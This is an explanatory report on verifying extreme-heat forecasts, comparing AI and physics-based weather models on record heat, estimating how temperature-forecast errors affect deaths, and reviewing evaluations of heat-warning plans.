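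Ferro and Stephenson recommend the EDI only after forecasts have been adjusted so that events are forecast as often as they occur. This adjustment removes any constant cool bias from the score, which is a major drawback for heat. Ferro and Stephenson therefore suggest reporting the bias as well.

### Which score suits rare, severe events

Meteorologists have argued about how to score forecasts of rare events since 1884, when Sergeant John Finley of the US Army published three months of tornado forecasts. More than 96% were correct, but a forecaster who never predicted a tornado would have scored 98%. Later that year Charles Peirce proposed subtracting the false alarm rate from the hit rate (H − F), a measure now called the Peirce skill score.

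Ebert and Milne (2022), in *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification*, argue that the Peirce score is the only score in the literature fit for rare and severe events. They want a score that corrects for lucky guesses, judges the forecasts against the events rather than the reverse, and treats a miss as worse than a false alarm. In their example, two forecasters each have 5 hits and 500 correct negatives. Forecaster A has 5 false alarms and 1 miss, while forecaster B has 1 false alarm and 5 misses. Both have an accuracy of 98.8%, but the Peirce score is 0.82 for A and 0.50 for B.

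This is a good argument for weighting misses heavily, but in this score the base rate alone sets the weight. If an event happens on 0.1% of days, one miss counts as much as 999 false alarms. In the right-hand column of the table, raising the number of false alarms from 75 to 1,000 would lower H − F by less than 0.01, although 98% of the warnings would then be false. H − F is also the peak relative economic value, which applies only to users whose cost-loss ratio equals the base rate. For record heat, those users would act on a probability of 0.1%. A probability that low might justify phoning a neighbour, but it would not justify cancelling a day's operations.

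The two scores therefore have different uses. The EDI helps a weather service check whether a new model handles extremes better than the old one. Odak, Perić and Lozuk (2026) found in *The Extremal Dependence Index (EDI)* that the index assessed wind forecasts consistently for both frequent and rare events. A planner considering a particular protective measure needs neither score and should calculate relative economic value at that measure's cost-loss ratio.

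### The forecaster's dilemma

People usually judge forecasts after a disaster, and Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) show in *Forecaster's Dilemma* that this habit favours forecasters who always predict one. They simulated 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a part that a forecaster could know and a larger part that nobody could. The perfect forecaster knows the first part exactly. The "extremist" knows it too but always adds 2.5, which is two and a half times the typical variation in the outcomes.

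| Forecaster | Mean squared error, all cases | Mean squared error, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Always forecasts the average | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

Over all cases, the extremist's error is ten times the perfect forecaster's. On the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist wins.

The perfect forecaster looks bad when judged only on extreme outcomes, because those outcomes are partly due to chance. In this simulation, when the outcome is 2, the perfect forecast averages 0.67, and when it is 3, the forecast averages 1. The shortfall grows from 1.33 to 2, although no forecaster could have done better with the same information.

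An Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public before the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. The scientists were later acquitted. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) describes how judging forecasters only on extreme events gives them an incentive to exaggerate the risk, because nobody checks the days when nothing happened.

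A heat service that wants to avoid missing heat events can lower its warning threshold without exaggerating its probabilities. Exaggerated probabilities would lead every user to act too often, including those for whom acting is expensive.

To score extremes fairly, evaluators have to keep every day in the sample. The commonly used continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) in effect adds up the Brier scores for every possible temperature threshold. A threshold-weighted version counts only the thresholds above a chosen level, but still includes ordinary days. Suppose the old record is 40 °C and the forecast is centred on 41 °C with a standard deviation of 1 °C, which implies an 84% chance of a record. If the temperature reaches 43 °C, the forecast is penalised for giving so little probability to temperatures that high. If it peaks at 38 °C, the forecast is penalised for the 84% chance it gave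 to a record.

### AI models on the records of 2020

A physics-based weather model solves equations for the motion and heating of the air. An AI weather model learns from decades of past weather how one state of the atmosphere follows another. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues reported in *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (August 2025) that AI models did worse than physics-based models at forecasting records. The journal version, *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, appeared in April 2026.

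The team used the ERA5 global reanalysis for 1979–2017, the years on which nearly all the AI models were trained, to find the highest temperature for each land square of about 28 km in each calendar month. Any higher value in the test year counted as a heat record. They did not update these maximums with later years, because the models had not been trained on those years either. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, fewer than one in a thousand of the cases tested. An unusually mild January afternoon counts the same as a deadly July one, so the results describe unprecedented warmth more than dangerous heat.

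One study compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with HRES, the single high-resolution run of ECMWF's physics-based model. Over all days, GraphCast and Fuxi had smaller temperature errors than HRES at most lead times. On record days, HRES was better at almost every lead time. Its advantage was largest at short lead times and shrank beyond five days. The results for 2018 were similar.

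The AI models forecast too few heat records, and those they did forecast were too mild. Two days ahead, the amount by which they underestimated the temperature grew almost linearly with the margin by which the old record was broken. HRES also underestimated record heat somewhat, but much less than the AI models did.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the AI models behave as if they had a soft ceiling near the hottest value in their training data. The models have few or no hotter examples to learn from, whereas physical equations apply equally to temperatures that have not occurred before. In a talk on the study, they noted that AI models had also done worse than HRES on the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave. In Carbon Brief's *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*, Fischer called the result a "warning shot" against replacing traditional models too quickly.

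### Does the ceiling exist?

The main objection is that the test compared different kinds of forecast. GraphCast learned by minimising squared error, which trains a model to predict the average of the possible outcomes. Pangu-Weather and Fuxi minimised absolute error, which trains a model to predict the median. HRES gives one possible outcome. If a heatwave is equally likely to bring 36 °C or 42 °C, the forecast that minimises squared error is 39 °C, which never happens. A single physical run gives about 36 °C or 42 °C and is right half the time.

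Even a perfect forecast of the average or median is therefore too low on record days, and by more when the record is bigger, as in the simulation by Lerch and colleagues. The straight-line pattern fits this explanation as well as it fits a ceiling.

Zhang and colleagues anticipated the objection and compared the trade-off between hits and false alarms at many thresholds, where HRES did better. To avoid selecting cases by outcome, they also compared errors only in cases where both HRES and a version of GraphCast had forecast a record. HRES had smaller errors in those cases too.

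These checks weaken the objection but do not settle the matter, because the ranking also depends on which data are treated as the truth. In October 2026, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues repeated the 2020 comparison on a coarser grid in *Beyond the record*. On heat records two days ahead, all three AI models beat HRES when the team measured errors against ERA5, but HRES beat all three when the team used ECMWF's operational analysis, its best estimate of the weather at the start of each forecast. The reversal persisted for records that both HRES and an AI model had correctly forecast.

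*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026) tests how much information a single forecast contains about extremes, regardless of its bias. The study converted each model's forecasts into probabilities with the same statistical method and scored them with the threshold-weighted CRPS. GraphCast scored better than HRES on monthly heat records at every lead time from one to ten days.

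This measures potential performance, because the team fitted the conversion to the same year that they scored. A weather service would have to fit it to past years, and the method can only assign probability to temperatures that occurred in those years. If they contain no record-breaking day, it gives every future record a probability of zero. In a parallel test on 2022, Biegert and colleagues found that HRES still did best at short lead times, which is when services issue most heat warnings.

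Other evidence suggests that missing examples are not the whole explanation. *Turning Up the Heat* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather and GraphCast forecast temperatures that were too low during heatwaves, most of all near the onset, and did so in the training years as well as later ones. GraphCast also forecast the unprecedented Dubai rain of 2024 well, perhaps because its training data included similar storms elsewhere. A record temperature for London may already have occurred in Madrid, so a local record is not always outside the range of a global model's training data.

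### AI ensembles on the records of 2022

Zhang and colleagues expected AI ensembles to have the same trouble, since they learn from the same past weather. Two studies from October 2026 tested this on forecasts for 2022, and in both, AI ensembles outperformed ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on most measures.

*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares two AI ensembles, WeatherGen (the operational version of GenCast) and the newer WeatherNext 2, with ECMWF's ensemble at lead times of 12 hours to five days. It also tests the ECMWF ensemble after a simple statistical correction of its average and spread, fitted to forecasts from 2018 and 2019, because weather services seldom use raw forecasts.

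| Ensemble | Records hotter than every run | Records observed for each one forecast |
|---|---|---|
| ECMWF, raw | 39–45% | 1.48 |
| ECMWF, corrected | 9–16% | 0.72 |
| WeatherGen | 11–21% | about 0.95 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 0.97 |

The middle column covers all lead times, and the right-hand column covers forecasts three days ahead. At three days, WeatherNext 2's Brier score for heat records was 24% better than the raw ECMWF ensemble's. WeatherGen's was 21% better, and the corrected ECMWF ensemble's was 14% better.

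In London, the temperature on 19 July 2022 was higher than in any of ECMWF's 50 runs, in the forecasts made both 36 and 12 hours ahead. But the AI ensembles, especially WeatherGen, gave a substantial probability to temperatures near the observed one. In Brussels, the AI ensembles initially forecast temperatures that were too high.

These figures treat ECMWF's operational analysis as the truth, and both AI models had trained on it. Against ERA5 the results were mixed. ECMWF's ensemble was better at predicting whether records would occur at a lead time of three days, and the AI ensembles were better at three and a half days. The two datasets often differ on which records occurred. ERA5 has about 623,000 for 2022 and the operational analysis about 796,000, but only 317,000 are in both.

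Wessel and colleagues therefore also checked the forecasts against 5,778 weather stations, which is the most convincing part of the study. WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for records by 10% three days ahead and by 19% three and a half days ahead. But 50–52% of the station records were hotter than every run of the AI ensembles, compared with 62–63% for ECMWF's ensemble.

Van Velthoven and colleagues tested forecasts from four AI ensembles, including WeatherNext 2, made two to ten days ahead on squares of about 170 km. Measured against ERA5, all four beat ECMWF's ensemble on heat records, by 18–34% on the threshold-weighted CRPS two days ahead and by 2–10% ten days ahead. Their advantage two days ahead grew to 55–62% for heat that exceeded the old record by two standard deviations of the month's yearly maximum.

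Much of the gain came from days without a record, so it does not prove that the ceiling is gone. Two days ahead, ECMWF's ensemble predicted heat that far above the old record about eight times as often as it happened, and the AI ensembles did better mainly because they raised fewer false alarms. When such heat did occur, WeatherNext 2 was 18% worse than ECMWF's ensemble on the ordinary CRPS. There were only 28 such cases, some probably from the same heatwave, so neither finding is secure. Part of the AI lead may also be an artefact, because ERA5 defined the old records and ECMWF's model has a slightly different climate.

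For ensembles, the gap that Zhang and colleagues found has closed and probably reversed for ordinary records up to five days ahead. For heat that beats the old record by a wide margin, there are still too few cases to tell. Both studies cover a single year, and ECMWF has since made its ensemble's grid finer. A stricter test of the ceiling would be to remove the extreme events from the training data, retrain the model and see whether it can still forecast them.

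### Missed warnings and false alarms

A forecast that is too mild can still trigger a warning. If the forecast is 36 °C and the temperature reaches 39 °C, a service with a threshold of 30 °C, such as Belarus's, will warn, though perhaps at too low a level, while one with a threshold of 38 °C, such as Greece's, will not. Under-forecasting record heat therefore matters most for the highest alert levels, which trigger the strongest measures, and for services whose thresholds are close to the record. Death records can show how many deaths such errors cause.

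In their test on 2022, Biegert and colleagues found that single-run AI models forecast records less often than HRES. Most of the AI models' errors on extremes were misses, while most of HRES's were false alarms. For heat, having fewer false alarms usually doesn't make up for having more misses. If protection costs 1 unit and an unprotected hot day causes a loss of 20, a false alarm wastes 1 unit and a miss loses 19 more than a hit. A model that avoids ten false alarms but adds one miss therefore leaves the planner 9 units worse off.

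Single-run AI models also raise many false alarms. According to *Weather Emulators at the Frontier of Heat Extremes Predictability* (2026), only 16–21% of GraphCast's extreme-heat forecasts worldwide were correct, depending on the lead time. Temperatures were above normal after about three-quarters of the forecasts, so many of the false alarms fell on warmer-than-normal days.

Lowering the probability threshold is the usual remedy for misses, but it fails when no run is hot enough. If a plan's trigger is 40 °C and all 50 runs stay below it, the forecast probability is zero, and even a 1% threshold will not activate the plan. The service has to widen or shift the ensemble first. Wessel and colleagues did this with a simple correction, which cut the share of records hotter than every run from around 40% to 9–16%. The correction also caused the ensemble to predict records about 40% more often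 than they happened, which is acceptable for most measures with a low cost-loss ratio.

In a press release, KIT (2026), the German institute where Zhang works, lists ways to improve AI models, such as adding simulated extreme events to their training data and combining the models with physical equations. Until that happens, KIT considers physics-based models "indispensable" for the most extreme events. The October results weaken that claim for ensembles, but a forecasting service can still benefit from running both kinds. For Brussels in July 2022, ECMWF's ensemble was too cool at every lead time shown, while the AI ensembles were too hot at first and then came down. A forecaster with both would have had a range that included the actual temperature.

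## Death records: what happens when the temperature forecast is wrong

The cost-loss rule assumes that people act on a forecast and calculates what that is worth to them. Death records can show whether people act on forecasts, because if more people die when the forecast was wrong, people must have been relying on it. In *Fatal Errors*, Shrader, Bakkensen and Lemoine (2023) looked for this pattern in every death recorded in the 48 contiguous US states between April 2005 and July 2017, using data on about 13.6 million combinations of county and day. Jeffrey Lazo, an economist who has valued weather information by other methods, called the work "potentially groundbreaking" in the Press Herald.

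Suppose two July days in one county both had an average temperature of 31 °C, but the National Weather Service had forecast 31 °C for the first and 29 °C for the second. If more people died on the second day, it was probably because residents had planned for milder weather.

To make this comparison, Shrader and colleagues used the official next-day forecast, in the version that morning news programmes usually broadcast, and averaged the day's minimum and maximum. The forecast error is the forecast minus the actual temperature. They compared days with similar actual temperatures, allowing for rain, the season and long-term trends in each county, and anything that affected the whole country on a given date. They added up the effect of an error on deaths over six days, because some people die days later and others die only a few days sooner than they would have anyway.

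The comparison is fair only if forecast errors are close to random. Forecasters already use what they know about the coming weather, so most of the remaining error is unpredictable. Unexpected humidity or air pollution, for example, could still have both upset the forecast and killed people directly. Adding humidity, wind and air pollution to the analysis barely changed the results for hot days.

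### Why accuracy can fail to save lives

Better forecasts do not necessarily save lives. When a forecast is too hot, people may take more care than they need to. If that extra care saves as many lives as are lost when forecasts are too mild, the errors have no net effect on deaths.

Suppose that 200 people die in a large city on a certain kind of hot day when the forecast is perfect. Suppose also that real forecasts are 2 °C too low half the time and 2 °C too high the other half.

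| What extra caution does | Deaths, forecast too mild | Deaths, forecast too hot | Average | Saved by a perfect forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always saves more lives | 206 | 194 | 200 | 0 |
| Makes no difference beyond a point | 206 | 200 | 203 | 3 |
| Does harm if the heat doesn't come | 206 | 204 | 205 | 5 |

Making the forecast perfect saves nobody in the first row, but it saves lives in the other two, because there the average risk of death across the two errors is higher than the risk with no error. A curve with this property is convex. Shrader and colleagues prove that, when errors are small and people value their lives highly compared with the cost of precautions, more accurate forecasts reduce deaths only if the risk of death is convex in the forecast error.

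They call precautions "protective" if taking more is always at least as safe, as in the first row, and "appropriate" if they work best when they match the weather, as in the last row. Drinking more water is closer to the first kind. Staying at home all day may be closer to the second if the flat is stuffy and the day turns out mild.

When forecast errors are small, the extra deaths they cause are roughly half the curvature of the risk multiplied by the variance of the errors. Halving the typical error cuts the variance by three-quarters, so it prevents about three-quarters of these deaths.

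### Mild forecasts on hot days

The table shows the change in deaths per 100,000 people for each extra degree of error, with standard errors in brackets. The average death rate is 2.245 per 100,000 people a day.

| Forecast daily average | Forecast too low | Forecast too high |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0 °C | −0.005 (0.006) | 0.013 (0.005) |
| 0–15 °C | 0.007 (0.004) | 0.004 (0.004) |
| 15–30 °C | 0.013 (0.005) | 0.002 (0.003) |
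| Above 30 °C | 0.073 (0.029) | 0.002 (0.014) |

On the hottest days, a forecast that is 1 °C too mild raises deaths by about 3%. In a metropolitan area of 10 million people, where about 225 people die on an ordinary day, that is seven more deaths, with a 95% interval of about two to 13. A forecast that is 1 °C too hot has an estimated effect close to zero, with an interval from three fewer deaths to three more. The pattern reverses in freezing weather, when forecasts that are too warm raise deaths.

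A 24-hour average of 30 °C is severe heat, for example a low of 24 °C and a high of 36 °C. Only about 1% of the observations are this hot, so the estimates are uncertain. The estimate for forecasts that were too mild also depends on the width of the bands used to group actual temperatures. The main analysis uses 5 °C bands. Within a band, a day that turned out hotter than forecast was probably one of the hotter days, so some of the deaths attributed to the bad forecast may be due to the additional heat. With 1 °C bands, the effect of forecasts that were too mild shrinks and the effect of forecasts that were too hot grows, while the average of the two stays the same. The results still support the value of accuracy, but the evidence that a falsely hot forecast is harmless is a little weaker.

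Over the whole temperature range, people aged 65 or older gained most from accurate forecasts, and deaths from heart disease and accidents were among those most closely linked to forecast errors. Errors affected deaths among white Americans but had almost no measurable effect among Black Americans and other groups. Shrader and colleagues doubt that people of colour simply care less about the weather, because heat is a relatively larger cause of death for them. They suggest that some people may not receive or trust the forecasts, or may have less freedom to change their plans, for example by skipping an outdoor shift.

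### How people used the forecasts

If forecasts affect deaths, people must be doing something differently. Shrader and colleagues looked for changes in behavior in about 144,000 time-use diaries. On days with a forecast average above 30 °C, and at the same actual temperature, each additional degree in the forecast was associated with 40 minutes less leisure and 28 minutes more housework and other tasks at home. Work also rose by about 12 minutes, though that could be chance. When the team allowed for a nonlinear response, the drop in leisure was nearer 20 minutes, so its direction is better established than its size.

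Household electricity use rose by 0.14% for each additional degree in the forecast on such days. A hotter forecast may keep people at home with the air conditioning on, which would fit both findings. Forecasts also appeared to save more lives in counties with more air conditioning, though this comparison does not establish cause. If air conditioning does make forecasts more effective, they may save fewer lives in countries where few homes have it.

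The team also asked 128 University of Arizona students what they would do if the next day's forecast was especially hot, and 69% said they would change their plans. The students answered for course credit, and their answers are weak evidence of how frail people in their eighties would respond.

Official heat warnings explain little of the result. Forecasts that were too mild could have killed people by keeping the weather service from issuing excessive heat warnings, but the estimates hardly changed when the team compared days with the same warning status. Most of the effect must therefore come from the ordinary temperature forecasts that people see on television or a phone. This does not mean that warnings are useless, which would have to be tested by evaluating the warnings themselves.

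### 2,200 lives a year

Halving the typical error of US day-ahead forecasts would save 2,243 lives a year, with a 95% interval of about 1,000 to 3,500. Shrader, Bakkensen and Lemoine's March 2022 draft estimated 1,700, so the estimate is sensitive to the choice of model. The last column gives what the public would be willing to pay for the same improvement, after subtracting the costs of acting on the forecasts.

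| Forecast daily average | Days a year | Typical error | Lives saved a year | Willingness to pay a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0 °C | 35 | 1.40 °C | 116 | −$0.6 billion |
| 0–15 °C | 136 | 1.23 °C | 790 | −$1.2 billion |
| 15–30 °C | 188 | 1.03 °C | 1,291 | $3.9 billion |
| Above 30 °C | 6 | 0.91 °C | 46 | $0.0 billion |
| All days | 365 | 1.15 °C | 2,243 | $2.1 billion |

The hottest days account for only 46 of the lives, because there are few of them and forecasts for them are already good. That estimate has a standard error of 109 and comes from a smooth curve fitted to the forecast errors. The straight-line slopes in the earlier table imply about 250, if forecast errors follow a normal distribution. With either estimate, most of the benefit comes on the far more common days between 0 °C and 30 °C. These include many summer days that would meet a European service's warning threshold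 but also many mild ones, so the 2,243 is not a count of heat deaths.

At the $9.5 million per life that US regulators use, the lives are worth about $21 billion a year. The public would be willing to pay only a tenth of that, because staying in and changing plans are inconvenient and running the air conditioning costs money. A sensible person takes precautions until the burden of the next one equals its benefit, so a few more add almost no net benefit. That person would still pay to be less uncertain about the danger ahead.

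That remaining benefit depends on how sharply risk curves upwards with temperature, and on how far people's responses to forecasts flatten the curve. On the hottest days the two estimates are 0.0048 and −0.0048, so they cancel, and the willingness to pay for better forecasts is close to zero. Neither number is distinguishable from zero, so the cancellation could be a coincidence. The negative values on cool and cold days are also hard to take literally, since they imply people would pay for worse forecasts. The theory assumes risk curves upwards with temperature, but on those days the estimates curve slightly the other way.

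Like the cost-loss rule, the calculation assumes that the same person pays for precautions and benefits from them. A care-home planner takes precautions to protect residents, so a result of zero is not a reason for the planner to ignore errors on hot days.

Over the rest of the century, the total willingness to pay comes to $112 billion, of which $22 billion is due to climate change. The National Weather Service costs about $1 billion a year. At the recent pace, halving the errors would take 22 years. Even if the Service spent its whole budget on this throughout that time, the cost in today's money would be $16 billion.

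### Projections to 2100

In *Weather forecasts become more important for reducing mortality as the climate warms*, Shrader, Thies and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis with deaths from 2004 to 2022 and asked how much forecasts might still improve. They again found that forecasts that were too cool increased deaths on hot days, while forecasts that were too warm had no significant effect. This supports the earlier result, but it is not an independent replication because most of the years and three of the researchers are the same. The new study used monthly death totals for each county, so the team inferred the effect of single days from the mix of days in each month.

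In early 2025 the team surveyed 48 US weather forecasters. Only 11 gave usable numbers, and the median forecaster among them expected errors to halve by 2100. Their answers ranged from errors shrinking by nearly four-fifths to errors growing substantially. The team asked about forecasts three days ahead but applied the percentage changes to forecasts one day ahead, which have improved at a similar rate.

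Heat deaths fall by 18% by 2100 if forecast errors halve, and by 25% if forecasts improve at the rate in the most optimistic tenth of the experts' range. The faster improvement would save about 2,900 lives a year even in today's climate, close to what perfect day-ahead forecasts would save. With strong warming, it would cut the expected rise in heat deaths from 7,500 a year to 1,800. These counts use the US population of 2004, so they would be higher if the population grows.

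"Hot" in this study means a daily average above 20 °C, which the average American experiences on about 135 days a year. A day with a low of 14 °C and a high of 26 °C falls just short. By the study's estimate, the safest daily average, when the forecast is right, is 27.8 °C. The 18% therefore covers a large part of the year, including days that nobody would call a heatwave. The broad definition largely explains why the 2023 study, which counted only days above 30 °C as hot, found that just 143 lives a year could be saved on hot days by 2100. Its total across all temperatures, for the same moderate warming, was 2,361, close to the roughly 2,600 that the newer study finds on hot days alone.

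The main projection assumes that people will keep responding to forecasts as they do now. When the team let responses change with forecast accuracy, the central estimates were similar but much less certain, because the projected accuracy is far better than anything in the data. In Columbia SIPA's *SIPA Report Finds that Better Weather Forecasts Will Save More Lives* (2026), Thies says that people who trust a nearly perfect forecast could be worse off on the one day it fails.

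There is some evidence that people adjust to forecast accuracy. Song found that people in China cut their working hours more in response to temperature forecasts when the forecasts of the previous half-year had been more accurate. In the US data, too, forecasts affected deaths more in counties where the forecasts were usually more accurate. Neither result separates false alarms from other errors.

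The 2026 study also matters for how services estimate the danger of heat. The hottest days tend to be hotter than forecast, so studies that relate deaths to temperature alone mix the effect of heat with the effect of surprise. A commentary on PreventionWeb concludes that unexpected heat causes many of the deaths such studies detect. For the same reason, warning systems that predict deaths from past temperatures, such as Italy's, may overestimate deaths in an accurately forecast heatwave.

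### What a falsely hot forecast costs

Forecasts that are too hot have almost no effect on deaths, which is encouraging for planners who worry about false alarms. This suggests that when a forecast is a degree too high, the main harms are lost leisure and a slightly larger electricity bill. Forecasts that are too mild increase deaths, so planners have good reason to act even when the probability of extreme heat is fairly low.

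But these estimates provide little evidence about false alarms, when a service announces a dangerous heatwave and the weather stays mild, or about the cost of cancelled operations and exhausted budgets. On the hottest days, the typical error was 0.9 °C, and the team capped the largest 1% of errors so that a few extreme ones would not drive the results. When the forecast was 33 °C and the temperature reached 32 °C, people were still preparing for heat that arrived.

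The evidence covers lead times only up to six days, so it does not show the value of forecasts two or four weeks ahead. When Shrader and colleagues added three-day or six-day forecasts to the analysis, errors in those forecasts also raised deaths, and the estimated effect of the day-ahead forecast fell by about a quarter. The original day-ahead estimate therefore includes some benefit from earlier notice. But they pooled all temperatures for this test, so it does not show how much a six-day forecast helps before a heatwave.

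The team also did not study what happens after several false alarms in a row. A simple calculation with the straight-line slopes shows why this matters. Halving the errors on days above 30 °C would save about 250 lives a year. Adding 1 °C to every forecast on those days, with no improvement in skill, would save about 380, because most forecasts that were too mild, and therefore deadly, would become too hot, which is harmless. This would work only while people trusted the forecasts, and anyone with a thermometer could soon learn to subtract the extra degree.

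## Warnings in operation: whether alerts reduced deaths and illness

The US death records show that people respond to ordinary temperature forecasts, with or without an official warning. To find out what the warning adds, researchers have to estimate how many people would have died on the same day without it.

Comparing days with alerts to days without them gives the wrong answer about whether alerts work, because services issue alerts for the most dangerous days. Comparing years is also misleading. *Bridging the evidence gap* cites estimates of about 2,200 heat deaths in Germany in 2025 and 16,000 in 2026, a rise too large to be explained by worse warnings.

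Most evaluations compare the years before and after a heat plan began, adjusting for temperature. In the review *Evaluating the socioeconomic benefits of heat-health warning systems*, 19 of the 23 studies mostly do this, and the European ones estimate that heat plans averted between 2% and 23% of expected deaths. But populations also adapt to heat without a plan, for example by buying air conditioners. *The effectiveness of heat prevention plans in reducing heat-related mortality across Europe* (Urban, Huber and colleagues, 2025) cites a comparison of nine cities before and after the 2003 heatwave. The risk of dying from heat fell in Rome and Paris, which had adopted plans, but also in Athens, which had not. It did not fall significantly in Budapest, Valencia or London, which all had plans.

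Governments also tend to adopt heat plans just after a disaster, so the "before" period in a before-and-after comparison includes an exceptionally deadly summer. The next few summers would probably have fewer deaths even without a plan.

### Ahmedabad and Spain, before and after

In May 2010 the temperature in Ahmedabad, in western India, reached 46.8 °C, and 1,344 more people than normal died that month. The city's heat plan, in full operation from 2014, combined public outreach, training for health workers and three levels of alert, starting at a forecast of 41 °C. In *Building Resilience to Climate Change*, Hess and colleagues (2018) compared the summers of 2014 and 2015 with those of 2007 to 2010. The death rate on a 47 °C day was 2.34 times the rate at 40 °C before the plan and 1.25 times afterwards. They estimated that the city avoided 1,190 deaths a year (95% interval 162 to 2,218).

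The estimate depends heavily on 2010, which supplied most of the data on very hot days before the plan. Without that year, deaths still tended to be lower after the plan, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Even with 2010 included, the death rate on alert days fell by only 5%, with an interval from a 27% fall to a 22% rise. Hess and colleagues also had to extrapolate the city's population from its growth between the 2001 and 2011 censuses, and they estimated that it was about 32% larger after the plan. If growth slowed after 2011, they expected too many deaths and so overstated the number avoided.

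A recent Spanish study has similar problems. In 2024 Spain replaced its 52 provincial alert areas with 182 smaller zones of similar climate. Linares, López-Bueno and colleagues (2026), in *How does geographical scale affect the effectiveness of public health heat-wave prevention*, added up the degrees by which each summer's hot days exceeded the local alert threshold. They then fitted a straight line for each province relating yearly heat deaths to that total. The average slope fell from 1.74 deaths per degree in 2015–2023 to 1.66 in 2024–2025, which implies 188 fewer deaths in 2025.

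That difference is not statistically significant, and the later period has only two summers, so each province's line for that period runs through just two points. The slope fell in 29 of 50 provinces, but if nothing had changed, at least that many would fall by chance about one time in six. The thresholds also changed in 2024, so a "degree above the threshold" meant something different in each period. This comparison cannot show that smaller alert zones are an improvement, though they may well be.

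### Cooler days as a control group

Montreal introduced a heat plan in 2004. *A Difference-in-Differences Approach to Assess the Effect of a Heat Action Plan* (Benmarhnia, Bailey and colleagues, 2016) used the city's cooler summer days as a control group. The plan was not active on those days, so any change in deaths on them must have another cause. The table shows average deaths per day in June, July and August, with hot days defined as those above 30 °C.

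| | Other days | Hot days | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2003, before the plan | 39 | 44 | 5 |
| 2004–2007, with the plan | 36 | 39 | 3 |

Deaths on hot days fell by five, but deaths on other days fell by three, so only the remaining two can be due to the plan. This calculation is called difference-in-differences. After adjusting for the month, week and day, Benmarhnia and colleagues estimated 2.5 fewer deaths per hot day, with a 95% interval from 5.4 fewer to 0.3 more. Over the 36 hot days of 2004–2007, that comes to about 90 fewer deaths.

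The method removes the effect of anything that changes deaths equally on all summer days, such as better hospital care, but not of changes that matter only in the heat, such as more air conditioning or publicity about the European deaths of 2003. To reduce this problem, the team limited the study to four years on each side of the plan's start. They also repeated the analysis as if the plan had started in 2000 or 2002 and found no clear effect, as they should if the method is sound. But the interval for the 2000 test runs up to 4.0 deaths avoided, so the test could easily have missed a bias as large as the plan's estimated effect. The median hot day was also 1 °C cooler after 2004, which may account for a little of the fall in deaths.

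When the team accounted for heat that built up over as many as five hot days, the estimate rose to 4.9 deaths avoided per day (0.7 to 8.2). This is plausible, since a plan that starts visits on the first hot day should help more as a heatwave goes on.

### Heat plans in 14 European countries

The largest evaluation so far, by Urban and colleagues, covers 102 places, mostly cities, in 14 countries between 1990 and 2019. For each place and each three-year period, they estimated how deaths rose with temperature from May to September. They then estimated how that relationship changed when a national plan began, allowing for a separate long-term trend in each of four regions. These trends matter because the risk from heat was falling in southern and western Europe and rising in the north and east.

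On the hottest 5% of days, about eight a season, the plans cut heat deaths by 25% (95% interval 20% to 32%), or 14,551 deaths in total. Excluding the summer of 2003, the reduction was 15% (4% to 24%). The lower figure is safer to use because many countries wrote their plans in response to 2003, and that summer's deaths make the years before the plans look worse than normal.

Even the 15% estimate depends on the assumption that each region's heat risk would have followed a straight line without the plans. If people in western Europe became more careful soon after 2003 for other reasons, the estimate would wrongly include that improvement as an effect of the plans.

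The reductions by country range from 10% in Portugal to 43% in Finland, but they do not show which plans work best, because the main model gives every plan the same effect on the relative risk of death. The differences come from each country's climate and underlying risk. When the team let the effect vary with how thorough a plan was, they found no clear difference. The least developed plans, in countries such as Finland, Sweden, Poland and Czechia, were alert systems with no follow-up actions. Either the alert alone provides most of the benefit, or the thoroughness scores, which came from national documents, are a poor measure of what local services did.

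Italian provinces introduced heat-wave warning systems at different times, so Pavanello and Valenti (2025), in *Mortality, Temperature, and Public Adaptation Policy*, used provinces still without one as a control group. Heat deaths fell substantially more in provinces with a system, and the information given to the public played a key part.

### The same heat, with and without an alert

All of these studies evaluate whole plans. Researchers can isolate the alert's effect by using forecast errors. Suppose a US weather office issues an alert when it forecasts a heat index, which combines temperature and humidity, above 100 °F (37.8 °C). If the index reaches exactly 100 °F on two days, but the forecast was 101 °F for one and 99 °F for the other, only the first day has an alert, largely by luck. The methods review *Evaluations of heat action plans for reducing the health impacts* calls this a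 natural experiment.

*Effectiveness of National Weather Service heat alerts in preventing mortality* (2018), by Kate Weinberger and three co-authors, covered 20 US cities in 2001–2006. Death rates were 0.5% lower on days with alerts, but the interval ran from 2.8% lower to 1.9% higher, so there was no clear benefit. Only Philadelphia had a significant reduction, of 4.4%, or about 45 deaths a year. Even if alerts did nothing anywhere, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one of the 20 cities showed a significant benefit. However, Philadelphia's alerts also triggered help for people at risk, and an earlier appraisal credited them with saving lives.

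In the later and much larger study, *Heat warnings, mortality, and hospital admissions among older adults*, Weinberger, Wu and colleagues (2021) used records of people aged 65 or older on Medicare, the federal health insurance scheme, in 2,817 counties from 2006 to 2016. They paired each alert day with a day without an alert in the same county and month whose heat index was within 2 °F (1.1 °C), excluding comparison days within three days of an alert. This gave 92,029 pairs.

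| Outcome | Change on alert days | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from all causes | +0.5% | −0.3% to +1.3% |
| Hospital admissions for heat stroke and similar causes | +9.4% | +3.8% to +15.2% |
| Hospital admissions for fluid and electrolyte disorders | +4.0% | +1.5% to +6.5% |
| Hospital admissions for kidney failure | +0.8% | −1.4% to +3.1% |

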